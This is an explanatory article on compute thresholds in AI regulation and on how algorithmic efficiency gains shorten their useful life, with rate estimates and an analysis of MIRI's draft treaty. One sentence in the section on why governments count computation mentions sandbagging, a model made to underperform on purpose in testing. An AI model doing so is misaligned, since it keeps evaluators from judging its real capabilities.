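# Algorithmic efficiency gains and the decay of fixed AI compute limits

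## Compute limits and why a fixed number ages

Compute limits are rules that attach legal consequences to the amount of computation, or "compute", behind an artificial intelligence (AI) system. The best-known limits are the 10^25 operations in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and the 10^26 in a US executive order of 2023, since revoked. Both numbers are fixed, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally able systems with less computation. A limit that keeps some capability out of reach in the year it is signed may therefore fail to do so a few years later. How soon that happens depends partly on what the number counts.

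### Totals and speeds

An AI model of the kind these rules cover is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, arranged in a structure called the architecture. In a *training run*, chips process text, images or other data and gradually adjust the parameters until the model predicts the data well. Most of the computation has traditionally gone into a long first phase, pre-training, after which developers refine the model on smaller sets of examples (fine-tuning). In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that fine-tuning usually takes about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding one small robotics model. They would count only pre-training, but EU lawmakers chose to count all compute used to improve the model before release, so the measured size of a run can depend on which rule is applied.

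The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format computers use for decimals. A training run has a total, in FLOP. A chip, or a building full of chips, has a speed, in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has covered and the chip's speed to the speed of the car. A chip's advertised peak is then the car's top speed, and chips in a real run seldom reach it, because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. The share of the peak that they do achieve is their utilisation. Together these give the total:

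total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × seconds of running time × utilisation

In Heim and Koessler's simplest case, one Nvidia A100, with a peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full utilisation. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 0.75 × 10^20. Nvidia's later H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s in the same number format, and analysts often convert other chips into *H100-equivalents* as a common unit. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 29,000 H100s for 100 days, or 2,900 for 1,000 days. The European Commission (2025) includes a hardware-based method of this sort in its guidelines for developers. Another method estimates compute from the architecture and the quantity of training data, so a developer can use it before renting any chips.

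### What a limit can count, and what follows from crossing it

Drafters can set a number for total computation or for computing speed. A *run threshold* applies to the total FLOP of one training run. A *cluster cap* limits the combined speed of chips that anyone may link together outside monitored sites. A *holdings cap* limits all the chips, or all the computing speed, that a state or firm may possess, linked or not. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) define a cluster broadly, as any compute that can be viewed as a single system, even if its parts are far apart. Developers usually put the chips in one place because communication over distance is inefficient. One of the paper's enforcement ideas is to physically limit the networking between chips, so that no one could join very many of them into one machine.

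A run threshold alone lets a developer own any number of chips and run any number of smaller experiments. A cluster cap limits the size of a run only by making large runs slow: 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation perform about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a run of 10^26 would take about eight years. A holdings cap affects more than training, since the same chips can also run finished models for users.

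Crossing a compute threshold can be unlawful, or it can trigger duties. The EU AI Act lets developers exceed its threshold, but according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer whose model counts as posing systemic risk must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure the model's safety and security. Heim and Koessler think compute is such a rough measure that a threshold should do little more than trigger duties like these. They would use it as a first filter, then test the model to determine which precautions it needs, and they would set the threshold higher for stricter requirements. Prohibitions are a harder case. Pistillo and colleagues include proposals to pause development of the most advanced AI among the policies that a compute threshold could make more definite.

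When a reporting threshold becomes outdated, regulators no longer receive reports on some models they would have wanted to examine, though they may still reach those models by another legal route. An outdated ban, however, permits what its drafters wanted to prevent.

### Why governments count computation

Most lawmakers would rather regulate what a system can do, but testers can't measure that until the model exists. Some developers and researchers forecast capabilities before training, but Heim and Koessler judge these forecasts highly unreliable because forecasters disagree so widely. Even a finished model is difficult to assess, because it is hard to prove that it lacks an ability and because a developer could make it underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

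Developers know the compute figure early because large runs cost too much to start without a plan. Heim and Koessler estimate chip rental at about $70 million for 10^26 FLOP and $7 million for 10^25, using a rental price they call optimistic. Outsiders can check the figure too, since a cloud company can confirm how much computing a customer used without reading the customer's code or data. Sastry and colleagues add that the hardware is hard to hide because a large run often needs thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips also can't be copied the way algorithms and finished models can, and Sastry and colleagues note that a handful of firms dominate several steps in making them.

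This matters only because compute is connected with capability. The connection rests on *scaling laws*, the relationships researchers have measured between the compute that goes into a model and the size of its prediction errors. Heim and Koessler describe how more compute goes with lower error, lower error with more capability, and more capability with more risk. Each of these relationships is loose, so they call compute a "very crude" proxy for risk. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" but still considers it the most appropriate measure for now, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

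The link has loosened further since those first thresholds. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, point to models that improve their answers by computing for longer when used, and to training on data generated by other models. They still conclude that training compute is the best proxy available before a model's release. Lennart Heim is an author of nearly all the papers in this section, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent researchers. In a 2024 critique, the computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that compute tracks risk well and warns that thresholds may soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she neglects the thresholds' modest role as a first filter. That reply supports a reporting rule much better than a ban, because no finer test follows a ban.

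### How the number loses its force

*Algorithmic progress* is the improvement in methods and data that reduces the FLOP needed for a given capability. Researchers state it as a factor per year. Suppose a capability needs 10^26 FLOP today and progress runs at 3x a year, a round figure used for illustration (measured rates vary considerably). The capability would need 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two, and 3.7 × 10^24 after three.

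Now suppose a treaty bans runs above 10^25 FLOP in order to keep that capability out of reach. On the day of signing, the parties have a tenfold margin. It lasts a little over two years. This interval is the limit's *protective life*, the time until someone can train the unwanted capability within the limit, and for a steady rate of progress it comes out as

protective life in years = log(FLOP needed today ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly factor)

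Starting with a stricter limit gains little time, because how long a margin lasts grows only with the logarithm of its size. A hundredfold margin lasts 4.2 years, compared with 2.1 for a tenfold margin, but it requires a limit of 10^24, which burdens ordinary research far more. If progress ran at 10x a year, the tenfold margin would last only one year.

The formula should use the rate of *catch-up progress*, the yearly fall in compute needed to match a capability that somebody has already reached. This rate may differ from the pace at which the leading developers improve, because followers can learn from whatever the leaders publish. Catch-up progress also weakens a cap on cluster size. The legal cluster of 1,000 H100s that would need eight years to reach the capability today could reach it in under eleven months after two years of 3x annual progress.

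A limit could instead be set in *effective compute*, which is actual FLOP multiplied by the efficiency gained since a reference date. A run of 10^25 FLOP with methods three times as efficient as those of the reference year counts as 3 × 10^25. In principle, such a limit would keep the permitted capability constant as methods improve. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute. There is no agreed performance measure for judging efficiency. Prediction error changes smoothly but corresponds poorly to real-world use, while benchmark scores correspond better but are easier to game. Effective compute also depends on results that are available only after training, and disclosing it could reveal a developer's methods. Limits therefore remain in plain FLOP, and a government that wants to keep the permitted capability constant needs *downward revision*, which means lowering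 the limit after it takes effect, by schedule, formula or decision.

Whether a compute threshold should fall depends on its purpose. Erben and colleagues would use the EU threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models at any time, which would mean raising it as the largest training runs grow. Heim and Koessler treat the rate of algorithmic progress as an upper limit on how fast a risk-based threshold might have to fall. It could fall more slowly, or even rise, if society gets better at handling what the models can do. They also note that a lower threshold would burden startups and academics by bringing them under regulation. The case for lowering a threshold is strongest when its drafters had a particular capability in mind and there is no reason to think that the world has since become safer from it.

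Cheaper chips affect compute limits differently from better algorithms, though people often conflate the two. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles about every 2.1 years. Cheaper computation doesn't change how many FLOP a capability requires, so a run threshold keeps its meaning, but more developers can afford to reach it. A holdings cap that counts chips loosens over time because each new generation of chips is faster. Drafters can avoid this by writing the cap in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, although a cap in either unit still weakens as algorithms improve.

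### Who gains when training gets cheaper

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Better chips and better algorithms both contributed, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) combines the two in a simple model. Hardware price-performance determines the compute budget *b* that spending *i* buys, b = f_h(i), and algorithmic efficiency determines the performance *p* that this compute achieves, p = f_a(b). So p = f_a(f_h(i)), and because both functions rise over time, so does the performance that any fixed sum can buy.

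The whole curve of performance against spending shifts each year, which has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more actors can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the *access effect*. A given sum also buys more performance, which they call the *performance effect*, and the actor with the most to spend benefits from this too.

In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz describe a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, none of whom can at first train a model with some "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the investor can train one first, then the company, and later the individual. By then the investor has moved on to something stronger. Heim and Pilz call the time between the first developer's success and its wide reproduction a critical period, in which governments can learn what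 the capability does and prepare defences.

The curves are conceptual and the model yields no dates. It assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone has the same algorithms, and that nobody uses a model trained by someone else. Pilz and colleagues relax each assumption. Corporate investment in AI rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021 and the leaders increasingly keep their methods secret, which widens their lead. Where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, the followers catch up. A developer that publishes a model's parameters immediately gives everyone the capability without their having to train a model, and no limit on training can undo that. Some dangerous abilities may never have needed much compute. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, a system that predicts protein structures, took 10^20 FLOP, about a thousandth of what the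 language model GPT-3 took in the same year.

Their model contains no legal limit, but one is easy to add. If everybody obeys a ban on training runs above a fixed compute budget, the best lawful performance is whatever current algorithms can achieve within that budget, and it rises every year. Large investors can no longer get ahead by paying for a bigger run, so their lead shrinks to what they know that others don't. The critical period shrinks too, because anyone who has the same methods and can afford a maximum-size run reaches a given capability at the same time. If the threshold only triggers reporting, the leaders can keep scaling as long as they report their runs, while the followers eventually train Capability X in runs too small to require reporting.

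## How fast the compute needed for a given capability has fallen

Published estimates of how much algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed for a given capability range from about 1.7x to 60x per year. This rate determines how long a fixed compute limit remains effective. Over three years, the lowest estimate would cut the compute needed to about a fifth, and the highest to less than 1/200,000. The estimates differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers have measured different things, only some of which matter for a limit.

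### Image classifiers

Researchers can measure algorithmic progress by finding the least compute that now reproduces an old result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown, then at OpenAI, did this for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of ImageNet test pictures. Hernandez and Brown trained most of its successors themselves from public code and counted the FLOP each needed to match that score. By 2019 the most efficient one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, which is a halving every 16 months, or about 1.7x a year. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, would have given an 11x gain over the same period.

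The result depends on some small choices, such as when training is counted as finished. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training pictures, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30x. The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, a 2017 system matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, which means the compute needed halved every six months. Hernandez and Brown thought that their method undercounted progress, because it starts measuring only when somebody reaches a result and so leaves out the advances that made the result possible. This omission doesn't matter for a compute limit on a known capability, because the limit has to hold only after somebody has reached that capability.

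### Language models up to 2023

Recent compute limits mainly concern language models, which learn by predicting the next piece of a text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, most of them at the research organisation Epoch AI, gathered 231 such models from 2012 to 2023, with their prediction scores on three standard bodies of text. The models differed in size, training data and date all at once, so simple comparisons of pairs would not work. Instead they fitted a scaling law with an extra term for the year:

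prediction error = A ÷ (N × e^(gY))^α + B ÷ (D × e^(hY))^β

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the quantity of training data and Y is the number of years since a reference date. A, B, α and β are constants. The rates g and h describe how quickly newer methods make each parameter and each piece of data more effective. A training run takes roughly 6 × N × D FLOP, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h.

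They tried about 90 versions of this model and kept the one that best predicted held-out scores. In that version, the compute needed halves every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x, and people who quote "3x a year" usually mean this estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives roughly 2x to 6x a year, citing a 2024 study.

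The estimate covers only pre-training, and it assumes that all developers in a given year have equally good methods. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, the paper's first author, Anson Ho, accepts that this objection may be devastating. Updated data have also widened the confidence interval, which he now gives as 1.5x to 64x.

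### Estimates that include newer models

Text prediction misses much of what developers have worked on since. From 2024 they began to release *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and the gains appear in benchmark scores. A benchmark is of little use once the best models answer nearly everything correctly, which often happens within a year or two, so no single one gives a long series. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined 38 benchmarks into one scale, using 1,324 scores from 179 models. They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve with the gap between the two. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

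C = k × log F + b

The slope k is the capability gained per unit increase in the natural log of compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach a fixed capability C falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The estimate is very sensitive to k. Estimating k requires models that share methods and data and differ only in size, and Ho and Denain's team had three such families, all versions of Meta's Llama with four models each. The average slope gave 6x a year. The two older families gave 5x and 4x, and Llama 3.1 gave 20x. Allowing for the uncertainty within each family, the range is 1x to 50x. The team distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to drop it. When they estimated k from every model with known compute, they got 2.7x to 3.5x a year. This probably understates progress, because newer models have both more compute and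 better methods, so some of the gains from better methods are attributed to compute.

They also ran a direct check like Hernandez and Brown's, sorting models into narrow bands of capability and tracking the least compute anyone had used to reach each band. Across the ten bands, the compute needed fell by 2x to 400x per year, with a median of about 10x. Such comparisons can be badly wrong over short intervals. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute, which annualizes to a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million. They considered the check unreliable and put it in an appendix.

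*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of MIRI, uses the same kind of comparison as its main method. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants states to limit AI compute by treaty, so it has a stake in the answer. Scher took models from 2023 to 2025 and combined Epoch AI's compute estimates with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10 points and so on), he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. At the median threshold, the compute needed fell 16x a year. An average weighted by his own judgement of the thresholds gave 57x, which he rounded to 60x. Overall, he expected a 20x fall over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

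One critic of the post suspected that two models, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 3, had inflated the result. Many people believe their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so matching them with less compute would look like very fast progress. Scher reran the analysis without the two models and got 16x and 44x. The critic withdrew the claim, though he still thought the drop from 57x to 44x was large for removing two data points.

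He also objected that single thresholds gave results from 2x to 30,000x a year, a spread he thought too wide for the method to be reliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but pointed out that almost all of the spread was above 3x. Both accepted that newer models may score better partly because developers tune them to benchmarks or because test questions have leaked into their training data.

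Scher and the critic disagreed less than their argument suggested. Both thought 3x was too low for catch-up progress, and both made a forecast about DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model from September 2025 with an estimated training compute of 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Scher predicted that by 29 September 2026 somebody would match its score with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirteenth, but expected the index to overstate the real progress.

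Ho's 2026 review estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about 10x a year across all training, including the stages after pre-training, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. He calls the evidence shoddy and the number a personal best guess. One of his cross-checks gives a slower rate of 2x to 5x a year, based on how much better OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does than GPT-3 on a general knowledge test after using about the same training compute. The recent estimates are also not independent. Ho is first author of both the 2024 and the 2025 paper, and Scher used Epoch AI's compute figures, so an error in those figures would affect several results.

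Other recent estimates are near 3x a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracks the price of running models rather than the compute for training them, and finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5x to 10x a year. After removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition, it estimates algorithmic progress at about 3x a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) pools four estimates, three of which work out to 2.5x, 2.7x and 3.2x a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, notes that some of the best-known figures agree closely, including a guess of about 4x by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one figure comes from pre-training up to 2023, another comes from the price of running models, and Amodei's is a guess. None of them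 measures how much training compute it takes to match a recent model, so none contradicts Scher.

### Gains that grow with the size of the run

The changes developers have visibly made don't easily explain a rate of 10x a year. At that rate, methods would have improved about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two designs look fairly similar. Ho suspects that much of the gain came from better training data. Another possible explanation is that some improvements help far more in large training runs than in small ones.

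Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this second explanation. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team changed one component of small models at a time and measured how much compute each change saved. Most changes saved less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the change of basic design, saved 7.9x, less than the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate savings. When the team included published estimates for changes they had not tested, such as better data and better ways of splitting text into units, the total came to about 76x, far below 22,000x.

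They next trained two designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM was a standard design for language before 2017, and the transformer replaced it and is now used in nearly all large language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, from needing 7.9 times less compute to reach a loose target for prediction error to 29 times less for a stricter one. Extrapolated to the compute of notable models in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the advantage becomes 352x. The 2022 "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data also depends on scale, and is worth a further 3.7x at that size. The other changes contribute a factor of 2.6. Multiplied together, the gains come to about 3,360x, and the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of that on a logarithmic scale.

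The study's scaling runs used at most about 10^18 FLOP, and less than 10^17 for the LSTM, so the result assumes that the curves stay straight over another four or five orders of magnitude. The legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP are even further out. The LSTM's apparent disadvantage could also shrink if developers put as much effort into tuning it at large sizes as they have into tuning transformers. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

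*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) is weaker evidence against the finding than it first appears. It regresses benchmark scores on training compute to test whether a given increase in compute improved scores more in later periods than in the baseline period of late 2022 to autumn 2023. The estimated return to compute was higher in every later period, but never by a statistically significant amount, and the estimates are too noisy to rule out a modest change. They also cover a time when developers had already moved to transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues likewise found that later improvements to the transformer hardly changed how it scales.

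Because efficiency gains depend on scale, rates measured in small runs probably understate what better methods have been worth at the sizes that laws regulate. But much of the measured progress before 2023 came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which developers can't make a second time. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of ever larger transformers, whose efficiency advantage grows about 63% a year when measured against the LSTM but doesn't grow at all when measured against ordinary transformers. A long average from the past is therefore a poor guide to the next three years unless another such change comes along. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* adds that the largest past advances took a great deal of compute to develop, which is relevant to whether compute caps would slow progress.

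### Which rate matters for a limit

Scher's figures and the median of 10x from the check in the Rosetta Stone paper directly measure catch-up progress, which is the relevant rate for a capability that some model has already reached. The 2.7x and 6x estimates describe how methods improved across the field or among the leading models. Catch-up can be faster because followers can read what the leaders publish, know that the goal is achievable, and can use the leader's model to train their own. If nobody has yet reached the capability that worries the drafters, the frontier rate is more relevant. That rate is harder to measure because it requires knowing how well an older method would have done with far more compute than anyone gave it.

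Training a small model on the outputs of a large one, called *distillation*, saves a great deal of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT for about 3% of its training compute. Estimates usually count only the small model's final training run, not the compute used for the large one. The Rosetta Stone paper excluded known distilled models from its main analysis, though including them only changed its estimate from 6x to 5x. Scher included them because a follower will use whatever models are available. Including them is the better choice for setting a compute limit, as long as strong models remain on sale or free to download. If their owners withheld them, followers would lose some of this help.

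Ho and a colleague at Epoch AI estimated that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. But these models use more compute to answer each question. Scher compares two models from the Chinese developer Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took roughly an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher on the index, but it wrote about seven times as much text to do it. A run threshold doesn't count compute used to run a model after training, so developers get the full benefit of such a gain. Under a holdings cap the benefit is smaller, because the extra computation uses up part of a limited stock of chips. The 2.7x figure excludes reasoning training, so it is too low for today's models.

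Benchmark tuning and leaked test questions, by contrast, make newer models look more capable than they are, so the compute needed for a given capability appears to fall faster than it does. To check for tuning, Ho and Denain's team compared models' capability on benchmarks whose results the big developers publish with their capability on benchmarks those developers ignore. Models did slightly better on the first group, by 0.12 units on the paper's scale, but random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences as large. At the paper's average slope, 0.12 units corresponds to about a factor of two in compute. That could matter if the true rate is 3x a year, but it can't explain a rate of 16x. The test would miss leaks that affect both groups of benchmarks alike.

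It is also unclear how well these rates apply to the abilities that worry regulators most. The studies cover image labelling, text prediction and general benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Of the 38 benchmarks in the Rosetta Stone paper, Cybench, which tests hacking, comes closest to measuring a dangerous capability. Hernandez and Brown found that rates varied widely between tasks, so the rate for help with biological weapons, for example, could be well above or below the average.

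For a compute limit on a capability that already exists, it seems better to plan for the compute needed to fall about 10x a year than 3x. Ho's best guess and the median of the Rosetta Stone check are both about 10x. Scher and his critic both forecast a somewhat faster fall on the index, though they disagreed about the method.

### What 10^26 FLOP becomes after three years

*The Closing Window*, an August 2026 paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites the whole range from 3x to 60x. The table applies four rates from that range to a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today. The last column shows how long a threshold of 10^25 FLOP per run would protect against that capability.

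| Yearly factor | After one year | After two years | After three years | Life of a 10^25 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 25 months |
| 6x | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 15 months |
| 16x | 6.3 × 10^24 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 10 months |
| 60x | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^20 | 7 months |

A cluster of 1,000 H100s would need about eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP. After one year of the requirement falling at 3x a year, the same cluster could train a model with the same capability in two and a half years. After one year at 16x, it could do so in six months. *The Closing Window* points out that compute-based control would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a dangerous model. An H100, which is a data-centre chip, performs about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. The requirement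 would fall from 10^26 FLOP to that level after roughly eight years at 3x a year, four years at 10x and a little over two years at 60x.

The bottom right of the table is not a realistic forecast. A single H100 could perform 4.6 × 10^20 FLOP in about two weeks, and GPT-3 took several hundred times as much. The fastest rates come from very short series. Scher's 30,000x comes from a threshold with seven months of data, and his thresholds with between seven months and a little over a year of data give rates of 17x and up. In his three series that run for more than two years, the compute needed fell 9x, 11x and 16x a year. The two faster series probably overstate the rate, because they begin with GPT-4, which scored far above their thresholds and so used more compute than it needed to reach them. The 9x series also begins with GPT-4, but GPT-4 scored close to that threshold.

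Fast progress over a few months can also come from a step that developers take only once, such as adding reasoning training or copying a much larger model. A gain of 16x or more in one year is plausible, and Alibaba's two models improved at a faster rate than that for seven and a half months. Nobody has yet shown that such a rate can last for three years.

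## A run threshold and a chip cap compared: the MIRI draft treaty

In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a complete draft treaty that limits the size of both training runs and chip clusters. The draft gives a number for each limit, so readers can work out how quickly each would weaken as training became more efficient. The team calls these numbers guesses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It defines superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The team accepts that governments are not yet willing to sign such a treaty.

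### The draft's limits and the link between them

The draft prohibits any training run above 10^24 FLOP. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site before it starts. Smaller runs need no approval. Post-training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty, has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. By mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP, and the public can download many of them. The coalition could not stop people from using those, but it could still try to limit how much people improve them.

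The cluster cap is 16 H100-equivalents. Anyone with a larger cluster must keep it in a declared facility that the coalition monitors. The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job, or are in machines whose connections carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. Two standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, would reach the cap, and a third would exceed it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals.

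How fast such a cluster works depends on the number format. Chips can also calculate with 8-bit numbers, and some with 4-bit numbers, which is less precise but faster. Epoch AI notes that developers have been moving to the shorter formats. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second in 8-bit as in 16-bit. The draft counts every 8-bit operation as a full FLOP, so a developer can't make a run look smaller by using shorter numbers. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s perform

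16 × (1.98 × 10^15) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second

At that speed they need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues call these assumptions realistic but optimistic.

The run threshold makes a run of more than 10^24 FLOP illegal, and the cluster cap means that a run of that size would take about two years on unmonitored chips. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes a 730-day training run as unprecedentedly long and adds that other states might detect it.

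The cluster cap does much less to enforce the rule at 10^22 FLOP. An unmonitored cluster of the maximum size could pass that level in a week and perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, fifty times as much, in a year. Scher and colleagues accept this because they expect models of that size to be harmless with 2025 methods. To make a hidden run of 10^22 FLOP also take two years, they would have to cap unmonitored clusters at about a sixth of one H100.

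Other proposals pair the two kinds of limit without linking them in this way. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) gives 10^20 FLOP/s for a cluster and 10^25 FLOP for a run as example thresholds for closer scrutiny. A cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and at 50% utilisation it would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over two days. The cluster threshold would therefore hardly delay a run in passing the run threshold. Enforcement would depend on inspectors seeing what large clusters were doing.

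MIRI's team set the ban's threshold at 10^24 FLOP largely out of caution, because nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence. A run of that size costs around a million dollars. It uses less compute than the runs behind some strong models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). MIRI left this gap partly as a buffer against algorithmic progress.

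### How long the run threshold lasts

With F for the FLOP that a capability needs today, T for the threshold and g for the factor by which that need falls each year, the protective life is

t = ln(F ÷ T) ÷ ln(g)

The table is for a capability that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, 500 times the draft's ban threshold of 10^24 FLOP. It shows how many years pass before that capability fits within the threshold, within what 16 H100s can compute in a year, and within the 10^22 FLOP that anyone may use without approval.

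| Yearly factor | Run of 10^24 FLOP | 16 H100s for one year (5 × 10^23 FLOP) | Run of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 5.7 years | 6.3 years | 9.8 years |
| 6x | 3.5 years | 3.9 years | 6.0 years |
| 16x | 2.2 years | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |
| 60x | 1.5 years | 1.7 years | 2.6 years |

Halving the threshold would add only about seven and a half months of protection at 3x a year and three months at 16x.

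These lifetimes are counted from today, but MIRI imagines the agreement taking effect one to two years after the proposal. At efficiency gains of 16x a year, the ban would then protect against this capability for another three to fifteen months. At 60x, it would protect for six months at most, and possibly not at all. At 3x, it would still protect for about four years.

The same delay would use up the buffer. If algorithmic efficiency improves 3x a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would achieve what 9 × 10^24 FLOP achieves today, which is more than DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B took. On the day the treaty took effect, developers could lawfully train better models than those two. MIRI would not consider this alone a failure, because its main aim is to prevent superintelligence. It suggests staying below the 2025 frontier only as a precaution, since nobody knows how far above that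 frontier the danger lies.

For superintelligence, F is unknown. If the true figure is ten times lower than the drafters assume, the threshold loses about two years of protection at 3x a year. The calculation also assumes that efficiency improves at a steady rate. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by 7.2x, which is nearly two years of progress at 3x. A discovery of that size would immediately shorten the life of any limit, and the coalition might have little warning. The draft therefore also bans much of the research that makes training more efficient. If the ban slowed progress to 1.5x a year, the threshold in this example would give protection for about 15 years.

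The formula also assumes that the developer starts from nothing. Someone who begins with a published model doesn't need to repeat its pre-training, which was done before the treaty. Partly for this reason, the draft allows only a tenth as much compute for post-training as for a new model. But that limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while improving one model through many runs of just under 10^23 FLOP. Inspectors would have to approve each run above 10^22 FLOP, however, and could refuse.

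### How long the cluster cap lasts

A cluster cap doesn't limit total compute, because 16 chips can perform more FLOP the longer they run. A two-year run reaches 10^24 FLOP, and a four-year run would reach twice that. The cap is harder to offset than this arithmetic suggests, because training methods keep improving during a long run. A developer who commits to a four-year run may finish after someone who waited three years and then trained an equally good model in a few months.

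There is a best length. Suppose the developer uses the best methods available on the day the run starts, and the cluster performs R FLOP a year. A run that starts t years from now must last F ÷ (R × g^t) years, so it finishes at

t + F ÷ (R × g^t)

The run finishes earliest when it lasts 1 ÷ ln(g) years, which is about eleven months at 3x a year and a little over four months at 16x. Any longer run would have finished sooner if the developer had started later with better methods. For the capability that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, the earliest finishing dates on 16 H100s are 7.3 years from now at 3x, 4.7 years at 6x, 3.2 years at 16x and 2.3 years at 60x.

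A large monitored cluster could perform a run of 10^24 FLOP in hours, so its operator could lawfully train the capability almost as soon as the required compute fell below the run threshold. The small cluster could train it between nine and twenty months later, depending on the rate of algorithmic efficiency gains. The cluster cap therefore remains effective slightly longer than the run threshold, but it can't make up for a run threshold that no longer prevents the capability from being trained.

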